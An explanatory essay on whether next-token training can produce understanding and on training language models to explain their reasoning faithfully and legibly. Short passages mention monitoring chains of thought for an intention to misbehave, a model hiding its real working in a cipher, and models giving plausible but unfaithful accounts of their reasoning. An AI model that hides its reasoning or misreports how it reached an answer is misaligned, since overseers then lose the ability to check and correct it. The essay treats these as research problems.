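# Training language models to explain their reasoning, and whether next-token training can produce human-like understanding

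## What next-token training is, and what understanding and explanation mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly calculating which piece of text is likely to come next. It learns to do this mainly through next-token prediction, in which the program estimates the next word or word-piece in a huge body of existing writing and an automatic procedure adjusts it to make the true continuation more probable. People disagree about whether such training can produce human-like understanding. This matters in practice because developers now build language models into tools for medicine, law and driving, where users want to know how the model reached its answer as well as the answer itself. One proposal is to train models to explain how they reached their answers in words people can follow. Whether that would help depends on what "understanding" and "explanation"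 mean, and researchers use both words in several ways.

### Next-token prediction

Before a model processes a sentence, software splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of words, word-pieces and punctuation marks. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the mathematician Geordie Williamson (2026) gives the example "I've never tickled an echidna!", which becomes ten tokens. The common word "never" stays whole, while "echidna" splits into "ech", "id" and "na".

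The same sentence shows why nobody can build a good predictor just by counting how often word sequences occur. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, imitated English by opening a book at random, reading until he found the current word, and copying down the word that followed it. This works for pairs of words, but longer sequences are often too rare to find. When Williamson searched for "tickled an echidna", Google found no examples on the internet. A model therefore has to assign sensible probabilities to sequences that weren't in its training data.

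The loss is the number that training tries to make small. Write p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) for the probability that the model gives to the token that actually came next, given all the tokens before it. The loss for that token is the negative logarithm of this probability:

loss = −log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

The loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If the model gave the true token a probability of 1, the loss is zero. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits, and 1/1024 gives 10 bits, so the loss is large when the model is confident in a wrong token. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their losses add. For example, two successive tokens with probabilities 1/4 and 1/2 have a joint probability of 1/8 and a joint loss of 3 bits. Training averages the loss over many passages, calculates how a tiny change in each of the model's adjustable numbers (its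 parameters) would affect that average, and moves them all slightly in the direction that lowers it.

Even a perfect model would not reach zero loss. When four continuations are equally likely, the best a model can do is give each a probability of 1/4, which results in a loss of 2 bits whichever one appears. Shannon called this unavoidable average loss entropy. The formula has no term for truth or for how the model arrived at its probabilities, so two models that assign the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one has memorised the passage and the other has worked it out.

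Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the main steps in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw information from the others, weighted by relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can bring information about "class" to the position of "it". The list for one position at one layer is called an activation. Researchers often find that a particular direction in the space of activations, called a feature, corresponds to something recognisable, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To write text, the program picks a token,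 appends it, and runs the calculation again.

The model that comes out of this stage continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it further on example conversations and on people's rankings of alternative replies. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring rule rewards good attempts, and training makes similar attempts more probable. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI reports using reinforcement learning to get models to write a long chain of thought, or reasoning text before the answer. OpenAI also credits pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment work together on its September 2026 launch page for GPT-6 Astra. A present-day model still emits one token at a time, but its training includes rewards for being right or helpful, which don't depend on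 matching what some author wrote next. The question of what next-token training can produce by itself is therefore narrower than the question of what current models can do.

### Three senses of "understanding"

In one sense, to understand a concept is to use it correctly across situations. Someone who understands "perimeter" can compute one for a triangle, estimate the fencing for a field and notice when a stated figure is too small. Behaviour is the natural evidence for this kind of understanding, provided that the test items are new. Millière and Buckner borrow a distinction from cognitive science between performance, how well a system does on a test, and competence, the underlying ability. A model can perform well because the test questions, or close relatives of them, were in its training text. It can also perform badly for reasons that have little to do with competence. Good experiments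 therefore include items on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will prefer "is", and only a model that has identified "keys" as the subject will prefer "are".

A more demanding sense of understanding requires that something inside the system mirror the structure of the subject. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes three tiers of understanding, based on the old philosophical idea that to understand is to grasp connections. A model has conceptual understanding when one internal feature responds to different descriptions of the same thing. It understands the state of the world when it links such features into facts and revises the links as the situation changes. It has principled understanding, the highest tier, when a compact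 mechanism replaces a collection of memorised cases.

Behaviour alone cannot establish any of this, since a large enough store of memorised answers would behave the same way on the questions it covers. The evidence has to come from activations, and Millière and Buckner set two requirements. The activations must carry the relevant information, which researchers check by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect it. The model must also use that information, which they check by altering the activations and watching the output. In the cabinet example, a researcher would train a probe to detect whether the subject is singular or plural, then erase that information to see whether agreement breaks down. Experiments that Millière and Buckner survey found that it does. Researchers can also examine errors. If the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, the probe should classify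 the subject as plural, and correcting the activation should correct the verb. A positive result still holds only for the task tested, because, as Beckmann and Queloz stress, such mechanisms coexist with crude shortcuts in the same model.

In the last sense, understanding means grasping what words mean, or having some experience in doing so. Many people have this sense in mind when they deny that a machine understands anything. A system that learns only from text resembles a person trying to learn a language from a dictionary written entirely in that language, where each unknown word leads to more unknown words. Whether such a system can grasp meaning depends on one's theory of meaning. Some philosophers hold that a word refers to a thing through a historical chain of use that leads back to it, and on that view a model could inherit the reference of "echidna" from the people who wrote its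 training text. Others hold that meaning requires direct contact with the world. A theory therefore has to settle which facts about a model's training history count before those facts can help answer the question. The evidence about experience mostly concerns a model's architecture. Millière and Buckner report broad agreement that current language models lack features that leading theories of consciousness require, such as feedback loops that maintain an internal state, and disagreement over whether any computer could be conscious. A model's words might also refer to things even if the model experiences nothing.

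### Four things called an explanation

Teachers test understanding by asking for an explanation, and this works fairly well with people. An explanation from a language model is weaker evidence of understanding, partly because "explanation" can mean at least four different things. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes a school problem that helps to separate these meanings. The task is to find the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. By Pythagoras' theorem, the longest side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm.

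That last sentence is a justification, meaning an argument that the answer is right. The argument would be just as good if no model had ever seen the problem. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the computer scientist Oana-Maria Camburu, who warns against confusing such an argument with a description of how a particular model decided.

A chain of thought may contain the same words, but its role differs because the model writes it before answering, and every later token can depend on it. After writing "13", the model can use that number in its sum or ignore it. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes reasoning text that forms part of the computation from text that merely rationalises an answer the model would have given anyway.

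If the user asks "why 30?" after seeing the answer, the model explains an answer it has already given. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the difference in symbols. Let x be the question, y the answer and z the explanation. When the explanation comes first, the model draws z from p(z | x) and then y from p(y | x, z), so z may influence y, though the formula does not guarantee it. When the answer comes first, the model draws y from p(y | x) and then z from p(z | x, y). Here z cannot have influenced y, so it can only be a report, which may or may not be accurate. Both kinds of explanation are self-explanations, meaning a model's statements of why it gave its answer.

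A description of activations is about the numbers inside a model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, give the example of a direction in activation space that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", for which a good description is "city names". This describes what a component responds to but does not explain why the model gave a certain answer, so Li and colleagues also ask how the output would change if one replaced an activation or deleted part of the input.

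### Plausible, faithful and legible

An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it correctly states what produced the answer. Both definitions follow *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Reasoning is legible if a human reader can follow and check it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes legibility from quality, so confused reasoning that goes wrong still counts as legible if a reader can follow it.

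The triangle example shows that an explanation can be legible and plausible without being faithful. Barez and colleagues imagine adding a false line to the question, stating that 5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm. A model might then apply Pythagoras's theorem correctly, write in its final step that the sides add up to 32, and never mention the planted line. Every step is legible, and the explanation is plausible to anyone who does not redo the addition. On a harder problem, most readers could not do that check. The explanation is unfaithful because the 32 came from the prompt. Had the model written "I copied the total from your question", the explanation would have been faithful but a poor justification. (Barez and colleagues use "faithful" more strictly than most, reserving it for explanations whose steps are also sound.) An explanation can also be illegible despite being complete. If a model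 did its real working in a cipher, the text could contain everything that produced the answer, but the user could not read it.

On present evidence, legibility is the easiest of the three to achieve. Emmons and colleagues had a language model grade the reasoning of five 2025 models on hard problems they had solved, and the average legibility scores ranged from 97.3% to 99.9%. But a reader can follow every line without knowing which ones affected the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted a model many times from successive points in its reasoning about a geometry problem and counted how often it reached the same final answer. At one point the model had written that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and at another that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks look equally important, but the first left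 the chance of reaching that answer unchanged, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

The properties are also partly dependent on one another. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training for faithfulness alone raised legibility scores by 1.5 points on average, while training only for correct answers lowered them by 2.1.

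An explanation that is plausible but not faithful is arguably the worst kind. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* gives the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of the program's reasons. The judge would be better off with no account of the reasons.

### The proposal

The proposal is to train models to explain themselves faithfully and legibly. Developers would train a model to state what in its input or activations led to its answer, rather than leave researchers to work this out from outside. They would check the model's statements against experiments on it. Li and colleagues describe this as turning interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, into a capability of the models themselves.

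People want explanations from models for different reasons, which call for different kinds of explanation. Sun emphasizes users who must decide whether to rely on an answer, for instance when checking a news claim. Engineers want to find faults. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist, classifies the cyclist as a static sign and reports "no obstacles ahead", which sends its engineers looking for the wrong bug. Emmons and colleagues want overseers to be able to spot an intention to misbehave in a model's reasoning before the model acts. Li and colleagues see scale as part of the appeal, since a model that can describe its own components might supplement slow outside analysis.

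People also want explanations so that they can learn from a correct result. Williamson and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for computer programs with the help of a language model, on a problem about permutations. Overnight it found a program that built far larger structures than they had expected, and the mathematicians then spent several days working out why the program succeeded. They needed a justification, which would have been just as useful if it bore no resemblance to the system's search. The engineer and the overseer, by contrast, need an account that is faithful to how the system reached its result, even if that account is inelegant.

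Ordinary training does little to make a model's explanations faithful to how it reaches its answers. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models favours explanations that sound right. This is plausible because the models learn from explanations people wrote about their own reasoning, and then from raters who can see the explanation but not the computation. Developers also can't simply write out the correct explanations and train on those. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that whether an explanation is faithful depends on how the particular model decides, and each round of training can change that.

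## Arguments about whether text prediction can produce understanding

Philosophers argued about whether computers could understand language decades before anyone built a large language model. Some of their objections apply to every computer program, and others only to systems that learn from text. The main opposing argument is that predicting text very well requires understanding what it is about.

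### Searle's room and Block's machine

In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued against the view that a computer running the right program literally understands. He had in mind programs from Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although this is not in the story.

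Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for which characters to pass out when certain others come in. The rules identify characters only by shape. Unknown to him, the batches contain a story and questions about it, and the characters he passes out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He argues that a program is only a set of rules for manipulating symbols by their shape, and that a person can follow any such rules without understanding the symbols. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, however good the output.

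The best-known reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only one component of a system, and the whole system, including the rules and his notes, understands Chinese, just as a brain understands English although no single neuron does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand a word of Chinese. This doesn't follow as easily as Searle suggests, because much goes on in people's heads that they cannot report. Searle says that the part of the man that handles Chinese knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle", but this assumes what is in dispute. He complains that his opponents also assume their conclusion, since their only reason for crediting the system with understanding is that its answers are right. Both complaints are fair, so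 the thought experiment gives neither side much reason to change its view.

Searle also applies the argument to robots and brain simulations. If the program controlled a robot with a camera, he says, the camera's signals would reach the man as more meaningless symbols. If the program simulated every neuron of a Chinese speaker, the man could do the same job by opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, and Searle says neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese. If Searle is right, the way developers train a model makes no difference to whether it understands, so next-token prediction is no worse than any other method. He accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines. In his view, brains understand because of their physical causal powers, which a program alone does not supply.

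A year later, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block asked whether perfect conversation would at least prove intelligence. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so he imagines programmers listing every one in which the second speaker's replies make sense. A simple machine stores the list. Whenever the user types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. The machine would respond sensibly to anything, yet Block writes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". In his view, the programmers supplied all the intelligence, just as two chess grandmasters supply all the skill when someone plays both at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

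Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. Whether an explanation of behaviour is true also depends on how the system produced that behaviour. If someone asked his machine why it gave a certain reply, it would print a reason that a programmer had written in advance. The reason might be highly plausible, but it would be false, because the machine had only searched a list for its reply.

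One objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block cites an estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and a conversation has 100 sentences, the list needs (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, so a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute it.

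This reply works against the definition, but the size of the list matters for real models. Millière and Buckner cite research showing that language models can memorise only a limited amount and that they write text absent from their training data, so they cannot be Block's machine. They could still be a less extreme version of it. Block himself suggests that a machine with a modest store of conversations and a set of tricks might do as well as most people in such a test. Millière and Buckner describe a modern version of the sceptic's argument, in which models interpolate, meaning that they handle cases close to their training examples and fail on cases that are truly different.

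### Learning from words alone

The comparison with someone learning a language from its own dictionary comes from *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. In the easier version, an adult tries to learn Chinese as a second language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. This is very difficult, though people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar, relying on their own language and experience of the world. In the harder version, someone tries to learn Chinese as a first language from the dictionary alone. Harnad thinks this is impossible because no symbol would ever acquire a meaning.

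His solution is to connect some words to the senses. A learner stores likenesses of the shapes that horses cast on the eye, reduces them to the features that reliably separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to the result. The learner can then pick up other words from descriptions. For example, someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn what "zebra" means by reading that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

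Harnad aimed this argument at systems that follow explicit rules for combining symbols. He did not count neural networks among these systems, and he proposed them as the mechanism for learning sensory categories. His problem applies to a language model only because all its input is text.

One reply is that a huge body of text contains much more than definitions. It also records how people use words together, and these patterns partly match the relations between the things the words stand for. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, cite work in which researchers translated between languages by aligning the word representations of text-trained models, without being told which words matched. This resembles what decipherers do. Harnad could answer that decipherers need to already understand the words of one language. But Piantadosi and Hill also cite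 evidence that a text-trained model needs only a few examples connecting words to the world before it can connect the rest. If so, text-trained models are missing much less than the dictionary comparison suggests.

The most discussed argument about language models in particular comes from the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) in *Climbing towards NLU*. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the underwater cable and learns which words tend to follow which, until it can take one speaker's place. It has never seen any of the things they talk about, so its skill with the word "coconut" would not help it pick out a coconut.

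Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what a speaker intends to communicate by it. A system trained only to predict strings is given the language but not the intentions. Bender and Koller conclude that such a system cannot learn meaning, because a relation cannot be learned from one side alone.

Piantadosi and Hill reply that the two sides are not independent. Astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced those movements. Similarly, a learner might work out something about people's concepts from text because people used those concepts to write it. Whether text contains enough clues is then a question of fact, and we cannot settle it in advance from the definition of meaning.

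*Climbing towards NLU* defines a language model as a system trained only on string prediction, which excludes today's chatbots because they have also gone through post-training. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Mollo and Millière that post-training can give a model's internal states the function of representing the world. When human raters reward factual accuracy, training selects internal states that help the model get facts right. On this account, people provide the connection to the world that the octopus lacked, and a model would not need a camera or a body.

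In 2021 Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors gave the sceptical position its popular name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. A stochastic parrot strings words together according to how they combined in its training text, without any link to meaning. Its output seems meaningful because readers assume someone meant something by it. Millière and Buckner note that the objection is mainly about meaning, so showing that models write original sentences does not answer it. Many people nevertheless take the phrase as an accusation of copying.

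A better answer has to address what happens between input and output. Piantadosi and Hill argue that models, unlike parrots, have rich internal states that determine what they write. If those states capture how concepts relate, the words express content that existed before them, which is one thing people mean by intending to say something. Intending to achieve something by saying it also requires planning. In 2022, Piantadosi and Hill thought that models probably planned in some implicit way, though less well than people do.

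### Two theories of meaning that favour the machine

The reply to the octopus argument relies on conceptual role semantics, a theory which holds that a word's meaning lies largely in how its concept connects to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill give the example of postage stamps. A country could make stamps of clear glass, or stamps larger than a house for very large packages, and intelligent ants might use stamps made of scent. Few people have ever considered such objects, but anyone can see that they would be stamps, because their users would pay for them and attach them to mail to have it delivered. People could not have learned this from a list of actual stamps. Other terms, such as "perpetual motion machine", have a meaning even though no such thing can exist.

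On this view, a model that has learned how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery has learned part of what "stamp" means. Piantadosi and Hill count the ability to identify the object a word refers to as one more connection, which matters for some concepts and not others. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, and people once didn't know that water was H₂O, but both words already had some meaning for their users.

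Millière and Buckner list several difficulties. If a word's meaning depends on the whole network of concepts, then changing any belief could change the meaning of every word. Block, who helped to develop the theory, also required the network to connect to perception and action, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense. It is also unclear whether learned associations between words amount to inferences. A model might predict "delivered" after "stamp" without inferring one from the other.

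A thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that a word's conceptual role does not fully determine its meaning. Twin Earth looks exactly like Earth, but the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition, which Putnam calls XYZ. Before chemistry, people on both planets would say and infer the same things about "water". Yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because it has a different history on each planet.

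In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen apply this idea to language models. They imagine a logic student called Luke who reads one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this result. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Ants that happened to trace the same words in the sand would not have said anything about anyone. Luke has no more experience of Peano than the ants do, but he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

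A model's training text has the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a lack of sensory contact with the world does not stop a model's words from referring to things in it. They say the important question is whether the model counts as part of the community. They compare the model with Izzy, an imaginary person who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns language entirely through a screen. Most people would say that Izzy can refer to Peano, but they may be assuming that he has a mind like theirs because he is human.

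The strongest objection is that language models may lack the intentions needed to refer to things. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) summarises the philosopher Saul Kripke's account of how names are passed along historical chains of use. Kripke held that each link must preserve what the name refers to, which requires the learner to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that this cannot require conscious thoughts about reference, since small children have none and still refer to things. It may require an implicit intention to use words as others do, and they leave open whether language models can have one.

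Even if a model's words refer to things, that is little evidence that the model understands them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider a program that chooses each word by matching the previous 999 words against its stored text. The program will mostly copy whole passages, and its output will have meaning for the same reason that a photocopy does, even though a photocopier understands nothing.

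That result helps us judge explanations. If a model writes "I copied the total from your question", the sentence can be true or false because of what the words mean in English. So an experimenter can check whether the explanation is faithful without first deciding whether the model understands it.

### What good prediction requires

Optimists argue that the training task itself can require understanding. In a public conversation in 2023, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the example of a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the culprit on the last page. To predict the next word, which is the name, a reader has to have followed the plot and the clues. Williamson uses a proof from a graduate textbook on algebraic geometry with one symbol missing. Any mathematician can see from the style that the symbol must stand for a point. The rest of the paragraph does not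 show which point, but a reader who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be almost certain.

Training rewards this knowledge because it lowers the loss. Suppose the proof has mentioned eight points. A predictor that has learned only the style gives each a probability of 1/8, for a loss of 3 bits, while one that has followed the argument gives the right point a probability near 1, for a loss near zero. Williamson concludes that a system that is very good at next-token prediction "necessarily has some sort of understanding".

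This point about the task is sound, but it does not by itself show that any particular model understands. Training lowers the average loss over all tokens, and most tokens are much easier to predict than a missing symbol in a proof. A model can therefore have a low average loss while doing badly on the tokens that call for understanding. It may also have seen the textbook in training and fill in the symbol from memory. Even if the model gets new cases right, more than one process could produce those answers. Block's machine shows that correct output never logically guarantees a particular process, although storing the answers soon becomes unrealistic as the cases become more varied.

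A further problem is that perfect prediction would sometimes require more than the writer knew how to do. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the example prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A writer can easily produce such a sentence by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model that reads from left to right has to factor the number, and computer scientists generally assume that no efficient method exists for large enough numbers. Real models fail when the numbers are large enough. So even if perfect prediction would require an ability, a model trained on prediction may not have it.

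Sceptics can make the reverse mistake, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. A sceptic observes that developers trained a model to minimise next-token error, infers that it only predicts tokens, and concludes that it cannot reason. This argument ignores post-training, which rewards other things, and confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more offspring, but it doesn't follow that eyes do not see. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) similarly criticise people who call models "just" next-token predictors without saying which ability the models lack.

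The octopus argument avoids this fallacy because it concerns the information in the training data. Millière and Buckner agree that the data and the objective limit what a model can learn. They also warn against being too impressed by abilities that nobody deliberately trained. For example, a model's ability to produce reasonable chess moves is less surprising given that its training text included thousands of recorded games.

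### What Cao and Vempala proved

Cao and Vempala's main result, from December 2025, makes part of the optimists' case precise. They ask whether a model trained to predict one token at a time will also write convincing longer passages.

They measure this with a distinguisher, a program that reads a prompt and the k tokens after it and outputs 0 or 1. The prompts come from real documents, and the continuation is either the real one or the model's. The distinguisher's advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 in the two cases. For instance, a program that checks for grammatical errors might output 1 on 30% of the model's continuations and 10% of the real ones, an advantage of 0.2. If no distinguisher up to a given size has an advantage greater than ε, the model is ε-indistinguishable from its training text over k tokens. This resembles a Turing test in which the judge is a small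 program.

The theorem applies to recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a working memory forward. Let ℓ be the maximum size of the distinguishers, which are also recurrent networks and have a limit on their running time. Cao and Vempala prove that minimising next-token loss is enough to produce an ε-indistinguishable model. With probability at least 0.9, one only has to try two model sizes. The size needed grows in proportion to

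(k²/ε⁴) × (ℓ + k)

and does not depend on the length of the documents.

The proof uses any successful distinguisher to improve the model. Suppose a distinguisher outputs 1 more often on the model's text than on real text, with advantage α. For each block of k tokens that gets a 1, one can multiply the model's probability by e^(−α), then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. The model now writes such passages less often, and Cao and Vempala show that its average loss per token falls by at least α²/4k. The improved model, with the distinguisher built in, fits inside a slightly larger network. So if training a slightly larger network lowers the loss by less than ε²/4k, no distinguisher with an advantage above ε can exist, and developers can apply this test without knowing what a distinguisher would look for. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.01/40 = 0.00025.

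Cao and Vempala illustrate the result with mathematical derivations. If a small network can check whether a derivation is correct, and the training text contains correct ones, then a large enough model with minimal loss will write derivations of up to k tokens that are almost always correct. This counters the view that training a model to predict one token at a time cannot, in principle, produce coherent reasoning over many steps.

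The theorem is much less informative about the models people use, which are mostly transformers. It also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for each network size, whereas actual training reduces the loss step by step and may stop before reaching that minimum. The guarantee allows the model an enormous running time, up to the distinguisher's time limit multiplied by (k·2ᵏ) raised to a power proportional to k/ε². With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, and taking the unstated constant as 1, this factor is 10,240¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with more than 4,000 digits. Cao and Vempala prove that this much time is enough. A model might need far less, but the theorem does not guarantee a practical running time.

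Even a guarantee without these limits would not settle whether text prediction can produce understanding. It would hold only on average over prompts like those in the training text, so it would not cover unfamiliar prompts, which are the best test of whether a model has understood something. It would also concern only the output text, so Block's machine could meet it if it stored the right conversations.

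### LeCun and Brown on whether text is too thin

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, accepts that models learn a great deal from text but argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. In a debate that The Decoder covered, he compared a language model with a four-year-old child. The model trains on about 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. The child has taken in roughly the same amount of data, about 10¹⁴ bytes, through the eyes. Within months of birth, children learn that objects fall and still exist when out of sight. LeCun said that language models struggle with basic physical tasks and that nobody has a robot that can clear the dinner table.

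His figures understate the case. The Decoder gives the capacity of the optic nerve as 20 megabytes per second. At that rate, 10¹⁴ bytes would take about 58 days of continuous input, and a child who is awake for twelve hours a day would receive more than 10¹⁵ bytes before the age of four.

LeCun also objects that the method does not carry over to video. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list everything that might happen next in a video. He says that twenty years of attempts to predict video pixel by pixel have failed for this reason. He favours systems that predict an abstract description of what comes next and ignore the unpredictable details.

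Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, answered that simple rules can produce complex results at a large enough scale. He argued that evolution produced complex life by favouring only having more offspring, and that minimising prediction error could be similarly productive. As evidence, he pointed out that models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and that researchers have found internal pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed. He saw no sign that progress was levelling off.

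Brown's evidence has become stronger since then. In 2026 Williamson, who had predicted two years earlier that models would not become useful to mathematicians, described recent advances as a turning point for mathematics. This counts heavily against the claim that systems built on text prediction can only imitate, but it does not show what prediction would have achieved without post-training.

It doesn't quite answer LeCun either. Mathematicians write down nearly everything that matters in a proof, but people seldom write down how to load a dishwasher, so a model could understand algebra well and still have a poor understanding of everyday objects. LeCun's comparison is also weak because bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, whereas a physics textbook states in a few lines what a child would need thousands of observations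 to find out. The comparison suggests that text is an inefficient way to learn about objects, but it doesn't show that learning about them from text is impossible.

### What argument alone can decide

Block shows that good conversation does not by itself prove intelligence. Inferring from a model's training objective that it lacks intelligence is also a mistake, known as the redescription fallacy. The remaining disagreement is largely about which facts matter. Searle thinks the system's physical make-up is decisive, so no discovery about a model's program could change his mind. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that what a word refers to depends on its history and on who belongs to the community that uses it. Piantadosi and Hill focus on the relations between a model's internal states, which researchers can study.

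Experts do not agree on any of these views. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-technology researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The paper also describes computer scientist Ellie Pavlick's view that the question is ultimately empirical and that researchers should examine whether models' internal representations have the structure that contact with the world is supposed to provide.

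Pavlick's approach suits the two senses of understanding that concern abilities and internal structure. It cannot settle whether grasping meaning also requires experience, but many practical questions do not depend on that. Argument cannot establish whether a model that fills in the missing symbol in Williamson's proof followed the geometry or memorised the page. An experimenter could find out by relabelling the points, since a model that had only memorised the page would tend to write the old letter.

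## Tests of whether models can use what they can explain

An exam covers only a tiny part of a subject, but teachers can trust the result because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways and are fairly consistent about it. A student who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will write every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question can expose the mistake. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that people who give language models exams designed for humans assume that models misunderstand things in the same ways as humans do.

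### When a correct answer proves understanding

Mancoridis and colleagues make the assumption precise. Let X be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function f that gives each piece of text a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it is not. One interpretation, f*, is correct. Let Fₕ be the set of interpretations that a person might actually hold. A keystone is a smallest set of questions, S, that people answer correctly only if they have the correct interpretation:

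if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Suppose people understand "haiku" in only three ways. Some know the correct rule, some think the pattern is 5-8-5, and some think any three-line poem counts. If a teacher asks them whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku, only those who know the correct rule will say no, so this single question is a keystone. A model could also say no, yet accept a 5-7-6 poem whenever it mentions autumn. Nobody designed the question to catch this misunderstanding, because no person has it.

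Mancoridis and colleagues say a model has "potemkin understanding," named after the fake Potemkin villages, when it answers every keystone question correctly but still misinterprets the concept. An exam written for people is a valid test of models if models misinterpret concepts only in ways that people can. Otherwise, a high score predicts high scores on similar questions, but it doesn't show that the model can use the concept elsewhere.

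The framework's weak point is that nobody has a list of all human misunderstandings, so nobody can prove that a given set of questions is a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues mostly used one question, which asked for a definition. They are confident that anyone who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. Many teachers would disagree, since students often memorise definitions they cannot apply.

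### Defining a concept and then applying it

The main experiment covered seven models and 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Each model defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct. When a definition was correct, the model then had to use the concept by classifying examples as genuine or not, generating examples that met extra conditions, and editing examples so that they became, or stopped being, instances of the concept.

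Mancoridis and colleagues give an example of a model failing to apply a rule it could explain. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then asked it to fill in the missing last word of the third line of a four-line poem. The other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", so the missing word had to rhyme with "out", but GPT-4o chose "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered no.

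If someone had asked GPT-4o why it chose "soft", it could have correctly repeated the ABAB rule, but that would have been a false explanation of its choice. A model that can explain a concept may therefore be unable to explain its own use of it.

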